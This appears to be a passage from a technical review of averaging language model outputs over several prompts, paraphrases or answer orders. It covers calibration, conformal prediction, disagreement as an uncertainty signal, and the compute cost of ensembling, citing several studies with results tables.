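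The researchers fitted the weights on 5 to 50 labelled comparisons, with 5, 10 or 15 prompts, and tested them on 14,400 comparisons from HPSv2, a collection of human preferences. The new method's ECE was 36% lower than the plain mean's, and its F1 score, which measures how well the judge predicts the preferred image, was 1.8% higher. Ordinary BayesPE, which learns a single set of weights, also improved calibration, but its F1 score was slightly lower than the plain mean's, so it wasn't clearly better than equal weights on these images.

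A second test, on images of people from different social groups, provides less evidence about calibration. The researchers assumed that an unbiased judge should have no preference between two images made for the same description, so the ideal confidence was always 50%. A judge could therefore get a perfect result by ignoring the images and always answering 50%.

### One corrected prompt against a corrected mean

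Weng and colleagues used the same labelled data to tune both the single prompt and the ensemble mean. For each of their seven models, they tried all 15 prompts with no correction, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and compared the 60 combinations by five-fold cross-validation on UnsafeBench's 8,109 training images. They kept the combination with the lowest NLL and refitted its correction on all the images. They chose a correction for the ensemble mean in the same way.

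Then they tested both on new images from UnsafeBench and, without any refitting, on HoliSafe-Bench. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Score | Passes per input | UnsafeBench: NLL | ECE | HoliSafe-Bench: NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected mean | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| One corrected prompt | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Corrected mean | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

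On UnsafeBench, the corrected single prompt had a lower NLL than the corrected mean for all seven models. The difference was statistically clear for six of them but small, at most 0.027 for any model. The extra 14 passes therefore gave no benefit when the labelled images resembled the test images.

On HoliSafe-Bench, the corrected mean had the lower NLL for six of the seven models, and the difference was clear for four. About half of its average advantage came from one model, Gemma-3-12B (a difference of 0.100). A likely explanation for the advantage is that the search found prompts that suited UnsafeBench in particular, while an average of 15 prompts depends less on the quirks of any one prompt. But a single change of benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule.

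Neither corrected score did well after the change. On HoliSafe-Bench, always guessing 0.403 gave an NLL of 0.685, barely worse than the corrected single prompt's 0.680. The corrected mean beat this constant guess for five of the seven models, and the corrected single prompt beat it for four.

For the mean over prompts, Platt scaling worked best for all seven models. For the single prompt, it worked best for five models and isotonic regression for two. Temperature scaling was never the best, probably because it can correct overconfidence but not a bias towards "safe" or "unsafe", which many of the scores also had.

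Weng and colleagues also did better by choosing the prompt and the correction together. When they instead picked the prompt with the lowest uncorrected NLL and then applied Platt scaling, the corrected prompt beat the uncorrected mean in only 6 of 14 cases, compared with 11 for the joint choice. For two models, the prompt picked this way ranked images worse than chance, and a correction that preserves their order can't fix that. After correction, overconfidence matters much less, so the best prompt is one that separates safe from unsafe images well.

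These results used thousands of labels. With only 50, a search over 60 combinations could easily pick one that did well by chance. Weng and colleagues also didn't test learned prompt weights, so it remains unclear whether BayesPE or a corrected single prompt makes better use of a small labelled set.

### Keeping false alarms below a target

Someone who runs a safety filter often cares less about exact probabilities than about how many safe inputs the filter blocks. For each score, Weng and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the safe training images, then used that threshold on both benchmarks.

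| Score | Safe inputs flagged, UnsafeBench | Safe inputs flagged, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One corrected prompt | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| Corrected mean | 6.0% | 17.4% |

Averaged across models, both scores had false-alarm rates close to the target on UnsafeBench but more than three times the target on HoliSafe-Bench. The rate on HoliSafe-Bench varied widely between models, from 2.6% to 27.0% for the ensemble mean.

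Better calibration on the training data couldn't have prevented the rise in false alarms. The corrected and uncorrected means had the same average false-alarm rates, 6.0% and 17.4%, because Platt scaling moves the scores and the threshold together, so the filter flags the same inputs. The false-alarm rate rose because safe inputs in the new benchmark had higher scores relative to the threshold, and the only way to detect that is to check labelled safe inputs from the new source.

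Averaging didn't make the filter much better at finding unsafe images either. At the 5% target, the uncorrected mean caught 29.7% of the unsafe images in UnsafeBench. A single uncorrected prompt, chosen for this target using the training data, caught 30.7% with almost the same rate of false alarms. On HoliSafe-Bench the mean caught more, 40.7% against 35.6%, but with slightly more false alarms.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

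Conformal prediction uses labels to produce a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. For each of n labelled questions, calculate 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own value of 1 − p is no higher than the cutoff.

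With 99 labelled questions, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the probabilities are, although poor probabilities lead to larger, less useful sets. It covers only the average over questions, so coverage could be 99% on easy questions and much lower on hard ones. It also fails if the questions change once the cutoff is fixed, for example because users word them differently.

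In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such sets robust to rewording. They had Qwen3-8B write six paraphrases of each question and averaged 1 − p over them. The probabilities came from a small neural network that they trained on labelled questions to predict the answer from the language model's internal activations.

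Xin and colleagues prove that the coverage guarantee still holds when only the test questions are reworded, provided that paraphrasing a reworded question produces the same texts, with the same frequencies, as paraphrasing the original. The averaged scores of original and reworded questions then have the same distribution. If the two distributions of paraphrases differ by at most ε in the probability of any event, coverage with m paraphrases changes by at most mε. This bound is loose, and with six paraphrases even an ε of 0.02 allows a loss of 12 percentage points. They don't claim that their own paraphrases meet the condition exactly.

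In their main test, they fixed the cutoff using original questions and then reworded the test questions. The table gives averages over five benchmarks with six options per question. The last column shows how many options entered or left the set when a question was reworded.

| Source of the probabilities | Coverage (target 90%) | Average set size | Options changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
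| Language model, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Language model, mean over six paraphrases | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Trained network, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Trained network, mean over six paraphrases | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Nearly all of the reduction in set size came from training the network. Training also raised accuracy on the reworded questions from 66% to 80%, so it did more than recalibrate the model. With the same network, averaging over paraphrases reduced the set size by only 2%, though it made the sets about 16% more stable under rewording.

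Averaging the language model's own probabilities (the ordinary ensemble mean) made the results worse. Coverage fell to 86.1%, and the sets changed more when the wording changed. Even on the original questions, where coverage was close to 90% with and without averaging, averaging made the sets larger on four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU, they contained 2.48 options on average, compared with 2.17 for a single wording.

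Poor paraphrases may partly explain this result. Qwen3-8B wrote them from the question alone, without the answer options or any accompanying passage, so some may have lost information needed for the answer. The average also excluded the original wording.

The trained network with averaging didn't always reach the target either. Over three runs with reworded test questions, its coverage was 85.5% on MMLU and between 87.6% and 93.1% on the other four benchmarks. When Xin and colleagues reworded the training and calibration questions in the same way as the test questions, coverage was between 89.9% and 91.5% on all five.

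## Disagreement between prompts as a sign of uncertainty

The ensemble mean doesn't show how much the prompts disagree. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5 for one image under every prompt, while for another image it gives 0 under half the prompts and 1 under the other half. The mean is 0.5 for both, but the model is unsure about the first image under every wording, whereas for the second it is always certain and its answer depends on the wording.

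Disagreement between prompts predicts errors. But when the model's probabilities are available, the confidence of the ensemble mean usually predicts errors at least as well, because disagreement already lowers that confidence. Neither signal reveals an error that the model makes confidently under every prompt.

### Uncertainty within and between prompts

Entropy measures how evenly a model divides its probability among the possible answers:

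H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

It is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and ln 2 = 0.693 when two answers have 0.5 each. The entropy of the ensemble mean splits exactly into uncertainty within prompts and disagreement between them:

1. Because p̄ is the average of the prompts' probabilities p_k, its entropy equals the average over prompts of −Σ p_k(a) ln p̄(a).
2. Replace ln p̄(a) with ln p_k(a) − ln [p_k(a) / p̄(a)].
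3. This gives H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + average of Σ p_k(a) ln [p_k(a) / p̄(a)].

The average of H(p_k) is the uncertainty within prompts. The remainder is the disagreement between prompts, which is never negative and is 0 only if all the prompts give the same probabilities. Tonolini and colleagues used this disagreement as their lower bound on a model's avoidable error.

Variance splits in a similar way. For a yes-or-no question, code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. An answer drawn with probability p of "yes" has variance p(1 − p), and

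p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of the p_k

The variance of the p_k is the square of the cross-prompt spread and also the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. The table gives both splits for the two images above and for the three prompts from the earlier Brier example.

| Probabilities from the prompts | Entropy of the mean | Within | Between | Variance, total | Within | Between |
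|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.688 | 0.399 | 0.289 | 0.248 | 0.126 | 0.122 |

Sampling one prompt repeatedly measures only the uncertainty within that prompt. If four prompts give probabilities of 0, 0, 1 and 1, a hundred samples from any one of them will all agree. The MIT EECS article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* likewise says that repetition measures a model's self-confidence, and that even a very good model can be confidently wrong.

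### Agreement as a confidence score

Counting answers is another way to measure disagreement, and it doesn't require probabilities. If four of five prompts lead to the same answer, the agreement is 0.8. Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023), in *Strength in Numbers*, tested this on ten multiple-choice datasets with T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, all long outdated. Agreement across prompts was better calibrated than the log-probability of the answer to a single prompt. Since five prompts can only give agreement in steps of 0.2, Portillo Wightman and colleagues also had a language model write more prompts to make the scale finer.

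In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and Chen (2024) applied the idea to commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. They gave users simple rules for rephrasing a question and measured confidence by how similar the answers were, which improved calibration over their baseline.

Comparing agreement across reworded prompts with a single prompt's probability doesn't show that rewording helps, because agreement among several answers to the same prompt might work just as well. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, drew 40 answers to one prompt for each question in nine reasoning datasets. For LLaMA-70B, the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer had a Brier score of 0.154, compared with 0.252 for the model's own probability. Even three to five samples improved calibration notably.

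Lyu and colleagues also point out that agreement doesn't reflect how the remaining answers are distributed. If the most common answer has 50% of the samples, the runner-up might have 45% or only 5%. They therefore tried subtracting the runner-up's share from the top answer's share, which gives 0.05 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. This worked slightly better than agreement for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but slightly worse for most open models.

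### Spending a fixed number of samples on more wordings

Cox and colleagues fixed the number of samples per question at 6 or 12 to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of extra samples. They divided these samples among one or more paraphrases, using 1,000 questions each from the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Because the answers were free text, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar answers. Their uncertainty score is the variance across answers at each position in the list, added up over all positions. Like the variance of a yes-or-no answer, it splits into variance within paraphrases and variance between them. The table gives the AUROC of this score for separating GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones.

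| 12 samples divided as | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording × 12 samples | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 wordings × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 wordings × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 wordings × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 wordings × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Using more wordings made the score better at detecting errors without requiring extra samples from the model. This is an improvement in ranking, though the paper calls it calibration. One sample from each of six wordings did at least as well as 12 samples from one wording, with an AUROC of 0.849 on TriviaQA and 0.696 on Natural Questions.

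The improvement seems to come more from covering several wordings than from measuring how they disagree. With four wordings on TriviaQA, the variance between wordings had an AUROC of 0.870 and the average variance within them had 0.869, both almost the same as the total variance. This comparison is rough, because with only three samples per wording, chance differences between samples also add to the variance between wordings.

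Cox and colleagues then compared the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which was trained further using human feedback.

| AUROC | Base, 1 wording × 12 | Base, 6 × 2 | Chat, 1 wording × 12 | Chat, 6 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

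Paraphrasing helped the chat model much more than the base model. The chat model was also more sensitive to wording by the paper's measure, the share of total variance that lies between paraphrases. With two wordings and six samples each, this share was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model on TriviaQA, and 32.1% for the chat model and 25.5% for the base model on Natural Questions. If wording made no difference, the share would still be about one sixth by chance.

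Part of this gap may come from the formula, which adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The constant sets the share to 50% when all answers to a question are the same. A chat model that repeats itself more would have more such questions, which would raise its average. With six wordings and two samples each, chance alone also gives 50%, and the gap between the models shrinks to about one point. The difference in how much paraphrasing helped is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this formula.

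Lyu and colleagues also found that models were harder to calibrate after instruction tuning. When agreement among samples was used as the measure of confidence, the Brier score was 0.183 for Mistral-7B and 0.216 for its instruction-tuned version.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and paraphrasing may have less of an advantage for current ones. Paraphrases barely changed the probabilities in the scenarios in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. When that happens, sampling several wordings is much the same as sampling one.

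Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's answers in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, and found that no method was best in every setting. The generally effective methods compare candidate answers with each other or combine several signals. Disagreement between prompt wordings could be one of these signals, but there is no particular reason to think it is the best one.

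### Choosing which answers to withhold

Weng and colleagues tested whether the spread across their 15 safety prompts identifies unreliable answers. They compared the 10% of inputs with the lowest spread to the 10% with the highest. The error rate, averaged over the prompts, was higher for the high-spread inputs in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest increase was from 13.0% to 52.1%, for InternVL3.5-8B on HoliSafe-Bench, and the smallest was from 39.8% to 48.1%, for Llama-3.2-11B on the same benchmark.

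Part of this increase is arithmetic, since two prompts that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. On InternVL's high-spread inputs, an average of 37.1% of the prompts disagreed with the majority. If the majority had always been right, the error rate would have been 37.1%, but it was 52.1%. So the majority answer was often wrong too, and spread carried information about errors beyond this arithmetic effect.

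A system can use such a signal to withhold its least certain answers and send them to a human. Weng and colleagues used the ensemble mean for every prediction and changed only the signal used to choose which predictions to withhold. They compared the cross-prompt spread, the entropy of the mean, and the margin of a single prompt, which is how far its probability lies from 0.5. The table shows in how many of the 14 cases each signal gave the best result on the remaining answers. Ties count for every tied signal.

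| Measure on the remaining answers | Spread | Entropy of the mean | Margin of one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, averaged over keeping 50% to 100% | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Error rate, keeping 90% | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Error rate, keeping 95% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| NLL, keeping 90% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| ECE, keeping 90% | 5 | 1 | 8 |

The entropy of the mean prediction usually reduced errors most, and the margin of a single prompt usually gave the best calibration on the remaining predictions. Spread across prompts never ranked first alone on any of the ten measures in the full comparison.

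Spread is the weaker guide to errors because it measures only the uncertainty between prompts, not the uncertainty within them. If all 15 prompts give a probability of 0.5, the spread is zero and a filter based on spread would keep the answer, although it is little better than a coin toss. The entropy of the mean includes both kinds of uncertainty and is at its maximum in this case. It also detects large disagreements. A spread of 0.4 is only possible if the mean lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the mean can't be confident when prompts disagree that much.

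With two labels, ranking answers by the entropy of the ensemble mean is the same as ranking them by its confidence, so anyone who has computed the mean already has the better signal.

Khan and colleagues found a similar result when they varied the order of answer options. They defined agreement as the share of four orders in which the model chose the same option as the average over all four. The table gives AUROC for models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 3 bits.

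| Model | Confidence, one order | Confidence, four-order mean | Agreement across four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 0.560 | 0.658 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3-bit | 0.499 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

The 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B's confidence with the answer options in a single order was nearly useless for detecting errors, but agreement between its answers across orders remained informative. The model strongly prefers the letter A, which a single order can't reveal. Reordering the options puts a different answer at A each time, so the model's answer changes and agreement falls.

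Agreement between prompts was no better than the confidence of the mean, and it is mainly useful when a service doesn't provide probabilities. Neither signal helped with the 3-bit model, whose accuracy was close to chance.

### A newer test on causal questions

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues tested agreement on a harder task with newer models. They asked 12 open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4, whether one variable directly causes another. For example, exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test, so exposure causes the positive test only indirectly. The correct answers came from six published causal graphs.

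Kumar and colleagues tested each model with five styles of prompt. One gave only the variables' names, one added definitions, and the others added worked examples, a request for reasoning, or both. They measured agreement as the share of the five answers that matched the majority answer. They also measured agreement between different models given the same prompt.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, models of 4–14 billion parameters | AUROC, 31–72 billion | Brier score, 4–14 billion | Brier score, 31–72 billion |
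|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across prompts | 0.661 | 0.772 | 0.176 | 0.127 |
| Agreement across models | 0.692 | 0.704 | 0.149 | 0.139 |
| Token probabilities, one prompt | 0.611 | 0.582 | 0.354 | 0.346 |
| Stated confidence | 0.358 | 0.448 | 0.364 | 0.320 |

Agreement did better than the other sources on every measure. The models' stated confidence was worse than chance, since it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

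The differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but this is weak evidence in either direction because the test had almost no power to detect them. With six datasets, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/32. Correcting for the six possible pairs of methods raises that to 0.1875, the smallest value the paper reports.

Two features of the design also limit the comparison. For the larger models, the majority answer across prompts was right 82% of the time, while the answer from token probabilities was right only 62% of the time, so part of agreement's better Brier score comes from better answers. The study also didn't include the ensemble mean of the token probabilities, so it can't show whether agreement adds anything to that mean.

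### Why prompts disagree

A model's answers can differ between prompts because the question is ambiguous, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because a paraphrase has changed the meaning. The amount of disagreement doesn't show which is the cause.

Researchers even give the same mathematical term opposite names. Cox and colleagues call disagreement between paraphrases epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from a fault in the model. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, call disagreement between prompts aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that no amount of learning could remove. The names differ because the prompts differ. A paraphrase is meant to preserve any ambiguity in the question, while Hou and colleagues used prompts that each resolve the ambiguity in a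 different way:

1. Have a language model write several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US."
2. Add each clarification to the question and estimate the model's answer probabilities from ten samples.
3. Average the probabilities and split the entropy of the mean into parts within and between the clarified questions.

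If the model is certain of a different name for each country, nearly all of the entropy comes from differences between the clarifications, and the question was ambiguous. The uncertainty remains within each prompt if the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, because there is nothing to clarify.

Hou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to test whether disagreement between prompts could identify the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked ambiguity.

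| Measure of ambiguity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers to the original question | 0.549 |
| Disagreement between prompts with different solved examples | 0.536 |
| Disagreement between clarifications written by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Disagreement between the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 |

Disagreement between prompts therefore measures different things depending on how the prompts vary. Changing the clarification revealed a lot about ambiguity, while changing the solved examples revealed almost nothing. The gap between 0.717 and 0.898 shows how much the results depend on finding the right clarifications. In AmbigQA, many ambiguities become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two.

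Paraphrasing can also clarify a question by accident. One AmbigQA question asks for the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. If a program rewrites it once with "in the United States" and once with "in Japan", the answers may differ even though the model can answer both versions correctly. Clarifying the question first and paraphrasing only the clarified version could reduce this problem. When Hou and colleagues clarified questions a second time, disagreement between the clarifications was much lower.

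Overconfidence also makes the split less clear. An overconfident model that lacks the knowledge to answer may still give a probability near 1 under each prompt, so its ignorance appears only as disagreement between prompts, or not at all. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, the entropy of the model's uncalibrated probabilities had a correlation of −0.001 with the correct entropy. After calibration, the correlation was 0.742. Hou and colleagues also note that their method relies on a well-calibrated model.

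Xin and colleagues warn that their method may suffer if the paraphrases drift in meaning or vary too little. Drift creates disagreement on inputs that the model has no difficulty with, while near-identical paraphrases create agreement that is weak evidence of how the model would respond to other wordings. Checking the paraphrases of the inputs with the most disagreement would catch drift, but not a lack of variety.

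### Errors that every prompt repeats

A model that gives the same wrong answer under every prompt shows no disagreement. In seven of Weng and colleagues' 14 cases, the prompts gave identical labels on essentially all of the lowest-spread inputs, and 15% to 30% of those labels were wrong. Such errors are less common than errors on high-spread inputs, but anyone who relies on agreement will accept all of them.

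In the causal study, requiring agreement between prompts removed only about half of the false edges. Of the edges the larger models predicted, 25.0% were correct. Kumar and colleagues then kept only the edges that at least four of the five prompts supported, which cut the number of edges by 44.7% but raised the share of correct ones only to 33.1%. About two thirds of the remaining edges were still wrong according to the published graphs, though some of those graphs may leave out real causal links.

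The models wrongly reported a direct cause for 40.0% of the pairs with an indirect link and 36.0% of the pairs with a link in the opposite direction, compared with 28.2% of the other pairs. They seem to detect that two things are causally related and then answer "yes" to the narrower question of whether one directly causes the other, a tendency that can persist when the prompt is reworded.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a way to identify the errors that rewording can expose. For each question that a model had answered wrongly, they varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. The classification requires the correct answer, so it works for diagnosing errors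 on a test set but not for warning a user about a new question.

Adding more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. Labels based on about ten paraphrases largely matched those based on all 30.

Even for semantic illusions, only about 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer for Gemma in the median case, and 13% for Llama. Averaging would therefore seldom correct such an error. If each paraphrase independently had a 17% chance of success, three paraphrases would all miss the right answer 57% of the time, and ten would all miss it 16% of the time. A small ensemble can still signal a possible error, but only if its wrong answers differ from each other.

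Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing such errors. The detection methods flagged answers like "I don't know" more readily than confident errors. They had particular trouble with confabulations, for which the model's internal signals were more informative than anything in its answers.

Another option is to check the answer against a second model, which may not share the first one's mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a single forward pass through the second model to measure how well the answer fits that model's predictions. This detected errors without labelled examples when the second model was at least as capable as the first. But for Mistral and Qwen on TriviaQA, whose capabilities differed by only one percentage point, one version of the score had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. That version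 can also penalise a correct answer for unfamiliar phrasing.

A second model doesn't help detect mistakes that both models make. For the smaller models in the causal study, agreement between models detected errors better than agreement between prompts, but for the larger ones it did worse. Nearly all the models tended to report too many direct causes, and this happened in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and dataset.

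## What averaging costs and how the cost can be cut

An ensemble of K prompts needs K forward passes per question, so fifteen prompts take about fifteen times as much compute as one. In the experiments below, three to five prompts gave most of the improvement, and sharing computation between prompts reduces the compute further. Skipping the extra passes when the model looks confident also saves a lot of compute, but it leaves the most confident errors uncorrected.

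### Counting the passes

Rotating the options takes only one pass per option, whereas trying every order would take 24 passes for four options and 40,320 for eight. Combining five wordings with four rotations takes 20 passes. Giving each of four wordings a different rotation takes only four, but it cancels a letter preference less exactly because the preference may vary with the wording.

Rewording also takes work before the model answers anything. Templates only have to be written once, and the safety experiment used the same 15 for every image, but each new question needs its own paraphrases. If a language model writes them one token at a time, a 30-token paraphrase takes 30 passes through the model, whereas reading the probability of an answer letter takes one. Someone should also check at least a sample of the paraphrases for changes in meaning.

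Reasoning multiplies the computation again. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer needs about 1,000 steps per run, and each wording needs several runs. Ten runs for each of five wordings would produce 50,000 reasoning tokens for one question.

The cost also rises when a provider hides the model's probabilities. GYROval noted in 2026 that commercial services rarely provide them for the option letters. Tonolini and colleagues point out that prompt ensembles still work in this case but require sampling answers repeatedly and counting them, which is more expensive and less robust. If the true probability is 0.8, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.13, and reducing that to 0.04 takes 100 samples. Rare answers are a particular problem for NLL. Twelve samples will miss an answer with a probability of 0.1 about 28% of the time, and if that answer is correct,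 its estimated probability of zero makes the NLL infinite.

Once sampling is necessary, though, using several wordings doesn't require more samples. The three prompts in the earlier Brier example had probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. Four samples from each would estimate their mean of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.10. Twelve samples from the second prompt alone would estimate its probability of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.14, and would give no information about the other two. For reasoning models and services that return only text, one sample from each of ten wordings is therefore a better starting point than ten samples from each of five.

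### How quickly the gains arrive

Weng and colleagues tested smaller ensembles by averaging over every possible set of 3, 5, 7 or 10 of their 15 prompts. The table shows results for the median set of each size, averaged over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The last column gives the share of sets with a lower NLL than a reference prompt chosen at random in advance.

| Prompts | NLL | Share of the full NLL gain | ECE | Sets that beat the reference prompt |
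|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.536 | 0% | 0.252 | 40.5% |
| 3 | 1.024 | 60% | 0.177 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.890 | 76% | 0.158 | 96.8% |
| 7 | 0.831 | 83% | 0.148 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 0.684 | 100% | 0.135 | 99.6% |
| 15 | 0.684 | 100% | 0.136 | 100% |

NLL improves somewhat more slowly with added prompts than the leveling-off formula for the Brier score predicts. That formula gives 71%, 86% and 92% of the gain from all 15 prompts for three, five and seven prompts. NLL depends heavily on inputs where most prompts are confidently wrong, and a small set may contain none of the few prompts that give the correct answer a reasonable probability. If only three of the 15 prompts do so, a random set of three misses them all 48% of the time, and a random set of seven 12% of the time.

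The jump between seven and ten prompts may come from a single template. For two of the seven models, the template that ranked images worse than chance was also much less confident than the others, so its moderate probabilities would keep the mean away from 0 and 1. A random set of seven prompts includes any given template 47% of the time, and a set of ten includes it 67% of the time, so the median set would start to include this one between those sizes.

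The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Among sets of five prompts, the best tenth had an NLL of 0.641 or less on average, and the worst tenth had 1.110 or more. The best of these sets had a lower NLL than all 15 prompts averaged together, but finding them requires labeled examples.

Tonolini and colleagues used labels to do this in their method, BayesPE. They learned weights for 20 prompts and then, for new inputs, ran only the prompts with the highest weights, varying the number from one to ten. They tested it with Mistral-7B on product reviews and two sets of topic-classification questions. NLL generally fell as the number of passes grew, both for BayesPE and for equal weights. On the product reviews, NLL was about 0.189 for all the methods with one pass. It fell to about 0.169 for BayesPE with five passes, and to about 0.178 for equal weights as the number of passes grew.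 These gains are far smaller than those on the safety benchmarks, where single prompts did much worse.

Labels also make it possible to correct a single prompt, which takes less compute per input than averaging, but finding that prompt takes compute too. Running 15 prompts on the 8,109 training images took about 122,000 passes per model. The chosen prompt saves 14 passes on each new input compared with the full ensemble, so the search saves compute overall after about 8,700 inputs, not counting the labeling.

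### More orders or more precise weights

Someone with a fixed budget could also spend it on a better model instead of more passes. Khan and colleagues tested one version of this choice on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B by storing the weights less precisely and using the savings to average over more answer orders.

Cost here means the number of bytes of weights the computer has to read, relative to one pass at the usual 16 bits per weight. A pass with b-bit weights reads (b + 0.25)/16 times as many bytes, where the extra quarter of a bit is for a scaling factor that 64 weights share. The total is therefore 0.39 for one 6-bit pass and 1.56 for four.

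| Weights and orders | Cost | Accuracy, 0.6B | ECE, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 0.182 | 67.4% | 0.240 |
| 6-bit, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 0.167 | 68.3% | 0.242 |
| 6-bit, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 0.033 | 72.0% | 0.097 |
| 4-bit, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 0.087 | 66.8% | 0.086 |
| 3-bit, four orders | 0.81 | 26.0% | 0.054 | 28.0% | 0.060 |

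For each model, Khan and colleagues made ten comparisons between several orders at low precision and one order at higher precision, at roughly similar cost. Extra orders gave clearly better accuracy in only two of the ten, and extra precision in seven. But in eight of the comparisons, the extra orders used 3-bit or 4-bit weights, which had already damaged the models. In the other two, where they used 6-bit or 8-bit weights, extra orders gave better accuracy for both models. For example, two 6-bit orders beat one 16-bit order by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger, at 78% of the cost.

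The best setup was 6-bit weights with as many orders as the budget allowed, up to four. For budgets below 0.39, it was 4-bit weights with one order.

The results for calibration differ from these results for accuracy. Four orders with 4-bit weights used about the same resources as one order with 16-bit weights and had slightly lower accuracy, but their ECE was less than half as large for both models. Most of that improvement reflects lower confidence, since AUROC was somewhat lower for the smaller model and about the same for the larger. The 3-bit models had low ECE even though their accuracy was close to chance.

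The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems. Khan and colleagues simulated the rounding with the simplest method, and better methods lose less accuracy at 3 and 4 bits, which would favour using more orders. They also calculated their unit as if every weight were stored at low precision, although they kept the table that turns tokens into numbers at 16 bits. If each pass has to read that whole table, a 6-bit pass takes 0.55 units for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. They didn't measure running time.

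### Sharing work between prompts

Batching means running several prompts together, so that the computer reads the weights once for all of them. By Khan and colleagues' measure, the second, third and fourth orders then require no extra resources. They conclude that anyone who can batch should average. Averaging raised accuracy by 12.6 points for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger at 4 bits. But batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic, which often determines how long a graphics processor takes to read a prompt.

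Reusing the computation for shared text does reduce the arithmetic. In most current language models, the internal numbers computed for a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If several prompts begin with exactly the same text, the computer can process that text once, store the results and continue from there for each prompt. A change near the beginning alters everything that follows, so the varied text should come last. For four versions of a 1,000-token prompt:

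| Identical text before the first difference | Tokens to process | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 900 tokens | 900 + 4 × 100 = 1,300 | 67.5% |
| 500 tokens | 500 + 4 × 500 = 2,500 | 37.5% |
| None | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 | 0% |

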